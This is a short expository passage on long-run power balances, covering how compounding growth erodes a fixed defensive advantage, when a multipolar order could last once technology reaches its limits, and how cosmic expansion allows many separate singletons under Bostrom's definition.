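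A fixed advantage of this kind protects a defender only temporarily if the other side keeps growing faster. Suppose two powers start with equal resources, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%. The faster one would have five times the other's resources after about 165 years and twenty times after about 307. The defender would have to keep up or find new ways to protect itself.

If technology reached its limits while several powers still had enough resources to defend themselves, no new invention could upset the balance. If they had also divided up all the resources within reach, each could grow only by taking from another, which strong defence would prevent. A multipolar order might then last indefinitely. But if one power had already taken control, the end of progress would help keep it in control, since its opponents could not hope for a new weapon.

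In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. No power could then rule them all, but the order would not necessarily be multipolar, because Bostrom's definition allows many singletons to exist at once if they are too far apart to affect one another.
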